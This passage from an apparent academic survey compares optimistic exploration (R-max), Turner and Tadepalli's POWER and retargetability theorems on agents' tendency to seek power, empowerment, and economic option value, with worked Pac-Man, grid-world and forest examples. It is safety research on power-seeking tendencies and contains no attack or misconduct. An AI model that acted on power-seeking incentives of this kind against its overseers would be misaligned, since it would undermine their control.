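Recent work on safe exploration usually adds a source of information or a limit on risk, because optimism alone cannot distinguish a good irreversible action from a bad one. Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. This approach gives up on finding the best policy in every environment, and it depends on the mentor not causing the disasters the agent is supposed to avoid.

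Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to environments with infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. They prove that both its regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps. This guarantee is stronger than asymptotic optimality, because an agent that falls into a trap still has to match what the mentor would have earned from the original starting point.

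However, the guarantee weakens quickly in complex environments. If the agent needs n numbers to describe how similar two states are, the regret bound grows as the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). That exponent is 0.75 for n = 1 but about 0.95 for n = 10, so with n = 10 the bound on loss per step shrinks very slowly.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents without a mentor in bandits, where an agent's choices don't affect the situations it faces later. The paper represents irreparable harm by letting losses be arbitrarily large. When the situations come from a fixed distribution, the regret of its cautious algorithm grows more slowly than the number of steps. This result doesn't directly apply to the unopened door, where the harm comes from losing access to other states.

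Robots can often leave an otherwise irreversible state, but someone has to provide the reset. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) treats a reset as an action the learner chooses and measures safety by how many resets it uses. In the example of the unopened door, R-max would need m resets to finish its trials, while a learner that never opened the door would need none.

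## How to test whether changing the reward redirects an optimistic learner

An optimistic learner opens the unopened door for almost any set of known rewards, so changing its task rarely changes that choice. Moving the reward does redirect an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, call this property retargetability and prove that it is enough to produce a tendency towards larger sets of outcomes, whether or not the agent is optimal.

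### The counting argument

The main example is the video game Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he reaches a junction where he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. He survives in two of the three possible outcomes.

There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so an agent that picks the best outcome survives in four of the six. The particular numbers don't matter. Whenever death is the best outcome, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each assignment in which death is best therefore produces two in which a fruit is best, and no two death-best assignments produce the same one.

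The general definition involves two sets of outcomes, A and B, and a parameter that can be permuted, such as a utility function. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is n-retargetable if n permutations do this and never turn different parameters into the same one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is n-retargetable, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit favour B as favour A. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that at least as many favour B. Pac-Man's choice is 2-retargetable from death to survival. In the full game, where staying alive keeps a huge number of outcomes available, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal.

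The agent doesn't have to choose well. One that picks the worst outcome also survives in four of the six cases, because the worst outcome is a fruit as often as the best one is. One that picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3 is more likely to survive than die in two cases and equally likely to survive or die in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as the permutations leave the set of options unchanged. A procedure that always chooses death is not retargetable, because permuting the utilities doesn't change its choice.

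A procedure can also meet the definition vacuously. An agent that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two thirds of the time under every utility function. The definition only constrains parameters that favour death, and this agent has none.

Thorstad names this theorem among the power-seeking theorems he examines. His objection to counting reassigned values also applies here because the count does not show which parameters designers or training are likely to produce.

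To run the test on a learner:

1. Choose the two sets of outcomes to compare.
2. Choose the parameter to permute.
3. Choose what to record, either the learner's next move or its policy at the end of training.
4. Run the learner under every permutation, or under a random sample if there are too many. Twelve states with different rewards have 479 million permutations, but 200 samples estimate the share favouring B with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.
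5. Count the permutations that favour each set. If none favours the smaller set, the learner passes vacuously.

Sampling can only check the theorem's prediction. The definition requires one permutation that works in every case, which is harder to establish. For an optimistic learner, the result depends mainly on steps 2 and 3.

### Permuting the reward and recording the next move

Suppose an R-max learner controls Pac-Man and hasn't tried any actions yet. It assigns the maximum value to both going left and going right. The true rewards can't affect its first move because it hasn't observed any, so that move depends only on how it breaks ties.

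| Tie-breaking rule | Survival under the six reward assignments | Retargetable from death to survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | Never | No |
| Always right | Always | Yes, vacuously |
| At random | Half the time under each | Yes, vacuously |

A learner that knows the map and collects first-visit bonuses survives under all six assignments. At γ = 0.9, going right is worth 1.9 because the junction and a fruit are both new, while going left is worth 1. This tendency to survive is real, but it doesn't depend on the reward. If the path to the ghost passed through two more new states, going left would be worth 2.7 and the learner would die under all six assignments.

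Rewards can redirect exploration once the learner has observed some of them. In the hub with ten familiar rooms and an unopened door, suppose that either one room or the state behind the door gives a reward of 0.9 per step and everything else gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and a ceiling of 1 per step, opening the door is worth 10 and going to a rewarding room is worth 8.1, so the learner opens the door in all eleven possible cases.

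If the door is five known steps away, heading for it is worth 5.9. The learner then goes to the rewarding room in ten cases and heads for the door only when all the rooms give 0. This change in distance alone makes its choice 10-retargetable from the door to the rooms. But if the reward is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the rewarding room is worth 5.4 and the learner heads for the door in all eleven cases again.

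### Permuting what the learner doesn't know

The counting argument applies to an optimistic learner's first choice if we vary which outcome the learner knows nothing about. Suppose it knows the map and knows that two of Pac-Man's three outcomes give no reward, but knows nothing about the third. It goes to the unknown outcome. Any of the three could be the unknown one, and in two of those cases the learner survives.

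Initial values work the same way. If the learner starts with estimates of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three outcomes and first tries the one with the highest estimate, it survives in four of the six possible ways to assign those estimates to the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli do not discuss this case, but their theorem covers it, with optimistic estimates in place of utilities.

The count can reverse when some outcomes are closer than others. Suppose the ghost is one step from the fork, each fruit is two steps away, and two of the three outcomes are unknown. At γ = 0.9, the learner values an unknown ghost at 9 and an unknown fruit at 8.1, so it goes to the ghost whenever the ghost is unknown. Two of the three ways of assigning the labels therefore lead to death. The theorem doesn't apply because swapping a near outcome with a far one changes the set of options.

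The result also depends on whether the labels belong to outcomes or to actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider a player in Montezuma's Revenge who has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If exactly one move is unknown and the known ones give no reward, an optimistic learner will try the unknown move, which is fatal in four of the five possible labellings. Permuting labels among first moves therefore favours death, while permuting them among final outcomes favours survival because most outcomes require it.

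These counts describe few real learners. A standard optimistic learner starts with the same value everywhere, so permuting its initial values changes nothing. Later, the states it has explored least are usually far from where it started, which makes some labellings much more likely than others.

### Permuting the reward and recording the final policy

At the end of training, the result depends on what the learner has explored. Suppose each game ends in one of Pac-Man's three outcomes, gives a single reward, and then restarts. The outcomes' rewards are 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order. The learner always picks the outcome with the highest estimate, tries death first when estimates are tied, and learns an outcome's reward exactly from one trial.

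| Initial estimate for every outcome | What the learner tries | Final policy survives in |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | All three outcomes | 4 cases of 6 |
| 0.5 | Outcomes until one gives more than 0.5 | 2 cases of 6 |
| Below 0 | Death only | 0 cases of 6 |

All three learners begin with the same move under every reward assignment. The most optimistic one then tries everything, so it learns where the highest reward is, and its final policy is as retargetable as an optimal agent's. The learner that starts at 0.5 settles for death whenever death gives 0.6 or more. Learners can settle this way in practice, since designers may set the ceiling below the highest real reward, as Szita and Lőrincz did for RiverSwim.

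The game has to restart for optimism to help. If the first death is permanent, all three learners die in all six cases.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a related result for a learner that chooses among five actions over 100 trials. With probability ε it tries a random action other than the one it currently rates highest. They compare one of the actions with the other four and conclude that the final policy is 4-retargetable, whatever the learner's initial estimates. The proof needs the learner to find the best action almost every time. The paper's lower bound on that probability is

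1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

which is 92% for ε = 0.1 but only 22% for ε = 0.01. The derivation also assumes that one trial of the best action is enough. This can fail if an untried action still has a higher initial estimate. A learner with high initial estimates for all five actions avoids both problems, because it tries each of them once in its first five trials even when ε = 0.

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, a learner whose behaviour converges to that of a retargetable procedure will show that procedure's tendencies after some finite time. If so, the learner's initial values, including optimistic ones, would eventually stop mattering.

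### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also ask whether changing the reward can make an agent leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, which requires finding a key. They first consider an agent that knows the whole game and chooses the highest-reward screen it can reach by step 1,000. Any screen can be assigned any reward. Most reachable screens require leaving the room, because a player who leaves can reach other rooms, items and scores. If these screens outnumber the rest by n to one, at least n times as many reward assignments favour leaving as favour staying.

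A reward function with a separate number for every screen is unrealistic, so the analysis also covers one that assigns a value to each of four items (keys, swords, torches and amulets). An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If all four values are positive, at least three times as many ways of assigning them favour leaving as favour staying.

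A learner also has to discover the other rooms. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, scored zero on this game in published tests, so it never picked up the key. It would have received the same rewards whatever the items were worth, so changing their values would not have changed its training or led it out of the room.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that swapping the values of the key and the sword can redirect a learner that can explore three more rooms. If it stays for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, so after the swap it leaves to get the sword. But they also list a final inventory with both items, which is worth more than the key alone for any positive values. A learner that found this combination would leave under every assignment of positive values, so it would pass the test without the swap changing its behavior.

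Their last example is Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores places it has reached, returns to them and explores from there. They expect it to be even more retargetable because it is "probably good at exploring" when rewards are rare.

| Decision procedure | Can changing the reward make it leave? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best final screen, knows the game | Yes | Proof, assuming that most screens require leaving |
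| Chooses the best items, knows the game | Yes | Proof |
| DQN | No | Inference from a published score |
| Learner that can explore three more rooms | Yes | Informal argument |
| Go-Explore | Probably | Expectation, without a test |

An agent can leave the room without being retargetable. Burda and colleagues' curious agent left it, but changing the value of a sword could not have redirected that agent, because its training ignored the game's rewards. An agent that receives both the curiosity signal and the game's rewards would at least get the experience that DQN lacked.

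Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable. For example, an agent rewarded only at its starting position should learn to stay there. Moving that reward to the end of the game should make it learn to finish the game, but most algorithms of the time could not solve a task with such a rare reward.

### Power relative to what the agent knows

Exploration can also make an agent more powerful, even if its optimistic values don't rank states in the same order as POWER. Turner and colleagues show this with an adjusted version of POWER that relies on the best plans the agent knows about.

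The example is the environment with astronomically many actions. From the starting state, the agent can reach five terminal outcomes, two through the left state and three through the right. At first the agent knows nothing and acts at random, so its expected reward is the mean of one draw. Later it knows how to reach every outcome except the two that each require one special action, so it can choose the best of three. With complete knowledge it can choose the best of five. The table gives the starting state's values for uniform IID rewards and γ near 1. The R-max values are derived for known rewards of zero and rescaled to a maximum of 1.

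| What the agent knows | POWER given this knowledge | R-max value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1 |
| How to reach three outcomes | 3/4 | 1 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 | 0 |

The agent's effective power increases at each stage, while its optimistic value stays at the maximum and then falls to zero. Ordinary POWER is 5/6 throughout.

Knowledge matters more when good outcomes are rare. If each outcome has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the agent's effective power rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and then to 0.05.

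Exploration can also reduce effective power if it leaves the agent in a worse position. For example, an agent that goes through the unopened door then knows its whole environment but has less effective power than before.

### Exploration bonuses in language-model training

Some recent methods for training language models are optimistic in the sense used here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes responses and learns from people's preferences between them. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) estimates a reward from these preferences, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and trains the model on the total. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives larger bonuses where past comparisons provide less information. Its guarantee assumes that differences in reward are a linear function of known features. The practical version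 takes its features from the language model.

Adding a bonus does not always make such training optimistic. Training usually also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses can fail to produce optimistic exploration under this penalty, and proposes a condition that a bonus must meet.

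*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives bonuses to answers that have rarely come up, on tasks where a program can check the answer, and places the method in the same tradition as R-max. Other methods encourage exploration without optimistic estimates. *LAD* (2026) keeps the model's responses varied without modelling uncertainty, and *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) adjusts how much credit each response gets according to how surprising it is and how often the model solves the problem. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) cites optimism as its theoretical basis but rewards longer reasoning. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the field has not settled on an exploration method.

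We learn little about POWER, even from the optimistic methods, when a model gives one response to each prompt and that response doesn't affect the next prompt. Every response then leads to the same future choices, so none puts the model in a more powerful position. Comparing optimistic values with POWER becomes meaningful when a model acts over many steps and its early actions affect what it can do later.

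## How empowerment compares with both measures

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed another measure of control, empowerment, in 2005. A state's empowerment is the greatest influence that an agent's next n actions can have on the state the agent observes after taking them. Its definition uses no reward function, and so no distribution of tasks.

The unit is the bit, and the definition uses entropy, H, which is the average uncertainty about an outcome. A state that is equally likely to be any of eight has an entropy of 3 bits. The influence of the actions A₁…Aₙ on the state Sₙ is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces the uncertainty about the state, a quantity called mutual information:

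Eₙ(s) = max [H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ | A₁…Aₙ)]

The maximum is over all probability distributions for the n actions, which are all chosen before the first step. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a channel, with the actions as input and the state as output.

In a world without chance, the actions determine the final state, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps, as Turner and colleagues note.

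The hub with k terminal outcomes therefore has an empowerment of log₂ k for any n, which is 0 bits for one outcome, 1 for two, 3.3 for ten and 6.6 for a hundred. The corridor has 0 bits throughout, like a dead end. POWER ranks these states in the same order.

However, POWER never exceeds 1 when rewards are between 0 and 1, while empowerment grows without limit, gaining one bit each time the number of outcomes doubles. This difference can change which action ranks higher when chance is involved. Suppose one action leads to a hub with three outcomes, and another leads with equal probability to a hub with a hundred outcomes or to a dead end. The second action has higher average empowerment (3.3 bits against 1.6) but slightly lower average POWER (0.745 against 0.75).

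Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment more than POWER. If a state has two actions, and each leads to its intended dead end 90% of the time and to the other one otherwise, the state's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. Its POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.63, so the state keeps four fifths of its POWER advantage over a dead end.

The next table gives derived values for the robot's building without the hatch and for the hub with ten rooms and an unopened door.

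| State | POWER, γ = 0.9 | Empowerment, one step | Empowerment, two or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.74 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Landing | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Closet | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Roof | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub with ten rooms and a door | 0.92 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Each of its rooms | 0.89 | 1 | 3.58 |
| Behind the door | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In both environments, empowerment sometimes gives equal values to states that POWER ranks differently, but it never reverses their order. R-max reverses POWER's order for ten of the 21 pairs of states around the door. An agent that seeks empowerment would never open that door, because doing so would leave it with no influence over anything.

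K-learning's form of optimism includes empowerment. For a hub with k equally uncertain outcomes, K-learning adds the term (log k)/β, which is the hub's empowerment, calculated with natural logarithms, divided by β.

### Empowerment in a model the learner is still building

Like POWER, empowerment depends only on the true graph, not on what the agent has yet to learn. A real learner has to estimate empowerment from its own model, and the estimate depends on how the model treats untried actions. Models commonly assume that an untried action is equally likely to lead to any state. Under that assumption, choosing between two untried actions has no influence on the predicted next state.

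For the hub with ten terminal outcomes, suppose that one trial shows exactly where a door leads and that the learner has found no rewards. For the R-max values, suppose also that the learner has tried staying in place behind each door it has opened.

| Doors tried | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment in the learner's model, in bits | 0 | 0.78 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 3.32 |
| R-max value | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

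The hub's true empowerment is 3.32 bits in every column. The estimate starts at zero and rises as the learner gains experience, whereas the optimistic value starts at the maximum and ends at zero. An agent that plans with estimated empowerment therefore has little reason to visit unfamiliar places. Trying the doors would raise the estimate, but the agent plans with its current model, which doesn't account for what it will learn.

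### Objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment gives counterintuitive results about an agent's control over its future. One objection is that someone has to choose the number of steps, n, and that this choice doesn't depend on the agent's discount rate. In the table of the two environments, empowerment needs n = 2 to rank the hall above the landing but n = 1 to rank the hub above its rooms, so no single n reproduces POWER's order in both.

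POWER also depends on how far ahead the agent looks, but it changes gradually. In the earlier comparison, a single exit to a hub with ten outcomes had less POWER than a choice of two terminal outcomes at low γ and more at high γ. The two are nearly equal in POWER close to the crossing point, at a γ of about 0.41. Empowerment changes abruptly instead. The single exit has 0 bits for n = 1 and 3.3 bits for every larger n, while the choice of two outcomes has 1 bit for every n.

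The choice of n can matter even when n is very large, because empowerment may not converge as n grows. If an agent can move from a hub into either of two rooms but must then come straight back, the hub's empowerment is 1 bit for odd n, when the agent can end in either room, and 0 for even n, when it must end in the hub. The hub's POWER, however, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, and Turner and colleagues prove that POWER always has such a limit.

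Empowerment also leaves out everything the agent passes through before the last step. For example, an agent in a building might first enter one of two waiting rooms and then one of two final rooms, where it stays. In one version of the building, each waiting room leads to a different final room, while in the other, both waiting rooms lead to both final rooms.

```
Separate routes:   start ---> A ---> C
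                   start ---> B ---> D

Crossing routes:   start ---> A ---> C or D
                   start ---> B ---> C or D
```

Empowerment at the starting state is 1 bit in both versions for every n, because the agent always has two possible positions. But if only A and D give a reward, the agent can collect both in the second version, where the routes cross, and only one in the first, where they are separate. With uniform IID rewards and γ = 0.5, the starting state's POWER is 0.62 with separate routes and 0.67 with crossing ones. At γ = 0.9 the values are closer, at 0.65 and 0.67, because the single step in a waiting room has less weight.

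Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the agent's influence on the whole sequence of states it visits, when it follows a fixed rule for which action to take in each state. The separate routes allow two sequences and the crossing ones four, so the empowerment of their starting states is 1 bit and 2 bits, respectively. The hub with two return rooms also settles at 1 bit, since the agent can follow only two different sequences, however long they are.

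The repaired measure still differs from POWER. A fork between two dead ends and a fork between two corridors of a hundred states both offer two sequences, so the measure is 1 bit for each. At γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.67 for the dead ends and 0.54 for the corridors, because two long corridors are usually worth about the same. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER for Markov decision processes because it is built from optimal value.

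### Experiments in grid worlds

Researchers disagreed for some years about whether empowerment makes an agent explore at all. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) describes two positions. One is that an agent can maximize its control without ever improving its model of the world. The other is that an agent needs an accurate model to control anything, so seeking control should lead it to explore.

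The experiments compared three agents in small grid worlds that give a reward only at the goal. The baseline agent learned from that reward alone. The curious agent also received a bonus for observations that a neural network found hard to compress and reconstruct. The third agent's bonus was the improvement in predicting the next observation when the predictor was also given the agent's action. Under several assumptions, this bonus favours high mutual information between actions and observations, which is a lower bound on empowerment. The table gives the number of steps, in millions, before each agent first succeeded in eight consecutive episodes, averaged over ten runs.

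| Task | Baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through three rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key and open a door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Fetch a key from one room to open another | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

In the first task, both bonuses helped greatly, and curiosity helped more. In the second, the differences were not statistically significant. In the third, the empowerment-inspired agent was significantly faster than both others. The agents always received the task's reward too, so the results show that the bonus can speed up learning a task, but they don't show that an agent seeking only control would explore.

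In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested that directly by withholding the task reward. Their grid contains walls, lava that ends the episode, and ice on which the agent slides unpredictably. The agent starts in a corner and must leave through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by crossing the ice or taking a longer, safer route.

The study compared three rewards. Novelty gives a larger reward for rarely visited states, information gain rewards transitions expected to improve the agent's model, and empowerment rewards the influence of the next action. The study also tested the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. A simple agent, which kept a table of positions and directions, ran for 10,000 steps in each of five rounds.

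The agent that sought information discovered the most states but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to learn to predict it and slid into the lava. The agent that sought empowerment stayed at the start and never died. The agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognized them, which gave it a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

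The definition helps explain why empowerment alone failed. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. In a cell with reliable footing, these actions have three different results, even in front of a wall, where moving forward leaves the agent in place. One-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, in every such cell, and the agent cannot raise it by leaving the corner. The agent's model also starts by treating all next states as equally likely, so unfamiliar cells look less controllable than familiar ones.

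A patient agent seeking POWER might not have left the corner either. If it can reliably walk back and forth through the gap, the cells on both sides have nearly the same POWER when γ is close to 1. The experiment shows that control is a poor motive for exploration in a world where moves are reversible, but Mantiuk and colleagues did not compute POWER, and their results don't distinguish it from empowerment.

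The test was repeated with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own compressed description of the world from images. Over a million steps, the empowerment agent explored its whole corner but still did not get through the gap. Mixing the two rewards helped again, though less than before.

Dreamer agents then trained without task rewards in four kinds of grid, which were harmful or harmless and predictable or random. Afterwards they had to learn tasks in new layouts. Training on novelty or information gain prepared them better for predictable grids, and training on empowerment prepared them better for random ones. In predictable grids, the empowerment agents settled in open areas far from obstacles. In random grids, they kept moving because standing still no longer preserved their influence. The information-seeking agents had trouble with walls that moved at random, because in practice they did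 not distinguish noise from what they could learn.

A much larger comparison favours curiosity. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer with 24 different exploration rewards and tested how well the resulting models supported later tasks. They sorted the rewards into curiosity, entropy (visiting varied states) and competency, which includes empowerment and methods for discovering distinguishable skills. Curiosity rewards performed best in 25 simulated movement tasks and in Craftax, a version of the survival game Crafter. Many entropy and competency methods beat random exploration in the movement tasks but gave no benefit in Craftax. The best method in Craftax scored 51% as high as an agent trained on the task's own reward.

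This is only indirect evidence about empowerment. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency methods did badly in Craftax because mutual information is hard to estimate from images, so a better estimate might change the result.

### People in open-ended games

People may be better than these agents at judging what will give them control, because they already know a lot about the world. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players begin with water, fire, earth and air and combine pairs of elements to make new ones, up to 720 in all. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The average player tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements, with no score to aim for.

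"Empowerment" has a looser meaning in this study, namely the number of different elements that a given element can produce when combined with others. "Human" can produce 83 and "alien" only one.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment, but simulated random players were not. Players were also more likely to continue playing after making empowering elements. Success in making combinations, by itself, made them more likely to stop, which Brändle and colleagues interpret as a wish to end on a success. A mixture of strategies, including a preference for elements they had rarely used, described the players best.

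The preference for empowering elements disappeared in a version of the game without recognizable names. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an untried action adds little to estimated empowerment. In the original game, players could seek control because they could guess what "human" might combine with before trying it.

The game also shows how much POWER can depend on patience. Suppose each inventory is a state and rewards are IID across states. An impatient player's POWER rises with the number of different inventories one combination away, so "human" is a good element to have. But elements are permanent, so making "human" rules out every future inventory without it. As γ approaches 1, each new element therefore lowers POWER slightly, although most players would say it gave them more to do.

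*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared people with trained agents in Crafter, a game where players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. People played for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or visible score. The sample was 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025). The agents trained for a million steps with a reward based on entropy, information gain or the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe, but none trained on empowerment.

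Adults explored more than the agents trained on entropy or information gain, by every score. The information-seeking agents did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. The entropy-seeking agents did worse, and they also reached less entropy than the other trained agents even though they were trained to seek it.

Among adults, progress through the achievements correlated with entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, it correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain, possibly because the children tried many actions that had no effect. In the 2025 version, the correlation with information gain was not significant for adults either, so that adult result seems to depend on the analysis.

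The correlation with empowerment is hard to interpret because of how Lidayan and colleagues measured it. They estimated each state's one-step empowerment from the player's own experience, treated untried actions as having random results, and summed the estimates over all states. A player who visits more states and tries more actions in them will usually get a higher total, whether or not they were seeking control. This may also explain why, in the 2025 version, empowerment rose steadily throughout play while entropy soon levelled off.

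For the same reason, exploration can increase this kind of empowerment even when the agent isn't seeking it. The information-seeking agents ended with more of it than the children did. Similarly, the agent with astronomically many actions gained effective POWER by learning where its actions led.

### When control and information conflict

A mixture of rewards works well when the agent can first learn about its world and then use what it has learned. In the display example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, the agent must permanently choose one or the other. The display belongs to a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. Inspecting the machine at startup shows the agent whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display permanently off. If the agent doesn't inspect the machine, the display stays on and the agent can choose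 which digit appears. It observes the alarm in either case.

An agent that skips the inspection at startup can never fully make up for it. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so in the worst case the agent can do no better than guess what the inspection would have shown.

Every policy that maximizes empowerment skips inspection. With the display on, the agent's choice of digit gives it 1 bit of influence at every second step, and with the display off it has none. The paper proves the result for any fixed n, whether the agent discounts future empowerment or maximizes its long-run average. The proofs are about the best policies for each reward, so better training would not change the result.

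Information gain is higher for inspection at every discount rate γ below 1, but without discounting it is 2 bits for every policy. Under the beliefs the paper assumes, an agent that watches long enough becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring, so both choices eventually yield the same information on average.

Like empowerment, POWER is higher with the display on. Suppose each display reading has a uniform IID reward. With the display on, each digit comes in one of two colours at random, and the agent picks the digit with the better average reward, so its expected reward is 0.62 per display step. With the display off, it always sees the same reading, and its expected reward is 0.50. The two choices have equal R-max values at startup because the agent has tried neither.

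The POWER calculation assumes an agent that already knows its environment, including whether the alarm will ring, so inspection doesn't increase POWER. For an agent that doesn't know whether the alarm will ring, finding out could be worth more than controlling the display if a later decision depended on the answer.

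## How option value compares with both measures

Option value is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. It requires both alternatives and uncertainty, because information is valuable only if the agent can still use it in a decision. POWER depends on the alternatives and optimism on the uncertainty.

### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

Suppose a diner books a restaurant for next week and doesn't know whether she will want fish or steak. The two are equally likely, and she values the dish she wants at 1 and the other at 0. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 1/2 to her, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 1.

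Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices of this kind. The person first picks a set of options and later picks one option from it. A preference for flexibility means that a set is always at least as good as any of its subsets. Someone with fixed tastes would value the combined menu exactly as much as the better of the two smaller ones, while the diner strictly prefers it to both. Kreps proved that one can explain such choices as those of a person who is uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu is then

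average over tastes of [value of the best item for that taste]

POWER has the same form as option value. The menu is the set of policies available from a state, and the tastes are the reward functions. A hub with two terminal outcomes has a POWER of 2/3, compared with 1/2 if it had only one of them.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that the standard versions of Kreps's model cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which tastes are likely. POWER has the same problem because doubling every reward doubles the optimal value, as a lemma in Turner's dissertation shows. A reward function with probability 0.1 therefore adds as much to the average as one with probability 0.2 and rewards half as large. A state can have high POWER because many likely tasks favour it or because a few unlikely tasks with large rewards do.

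*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model to a richer set of choices and obtained uniqueness results that his version could not provide. It also allowed a person to sometimes prefer commitment, as a dieter might prefer a menu without dessert. POWER cannot represent this preference because it assumes that the agent always chooses optimally under the reward function it ends up with, so an extra option never lowers its value.

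### Waiting for information

Economists developed a related idea for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered irreversible development. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

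For example, suppose keeping a forest for another year costs its owner 0.3 compared with building on it now. After that year, the forest is worth 1 more than the buildings with probability 0.4 and 1 less with probability 0.6. If the owner learns nothing during the year, he should build at the end of it, so he would lose 0.3 by waiting and should build now. If he will learn by then which is true, he can keep the forest if it is worth more and build if it is worth less. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.1 more than building now.

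Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, write the quasi-option value as

value of preserving if information will come − value of preserving if it won't

which is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4 in this example. The information raises the owner's best achievable result by less, from 0 to 0.1, because without it he would have built immediately. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value and the value of information in the overall decision are distinct, and that the second bounds the first. In this model the bound is from below, since the quasi-option value is never the smaller of the two.

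Investment theory has another option value, due to Dixit and Pindyck. According to *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014), quasi-option value is the value of learning if one preserves, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of preserving when one will learn. For the forest, quasi-option value is 0.4 and Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 0.1.

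The prospect of learning usually favours the more flexible choice, a tendency economists call the irreversibility effect. Attanasi and Montesano cite work by Epstein and others showing that whether this effect occurs depends on how the benefits vary with the amount preserved.

### When the irreversible choice is the untried one

An optimistic agent can make the opposite choice. Suppose a robot receives a known reward of b per step in a room with an untried one-way door. The reward behind the door is uniform between 0 and 1, and a notice at the next step will reveal it. Values are per step, so a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

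Opening the door now is worth 0.5 on average. If the robot waits one step, reads the notice and then takes the better option, it gets

0.1 · b + 0.9 · (1 + b²)/2

For b = 0.4, this is 0.56, so the robot should wait. Without the notice, it should open the door now, since the room is worth only 0.4. The robot should wait for the notice whenever b is above 0.24.

R-max assigns a value of 1 to opening the door and at most 0.1b + 0.9 to waiting a step, so it opens the door immediately for any b below 1. Its model already assigns the maximum reward to the unknown side, so the notice cannot raise that value. For the earlier unopened door, no notice is coming and the quasi-option value is zero, but R-max still opens the door.

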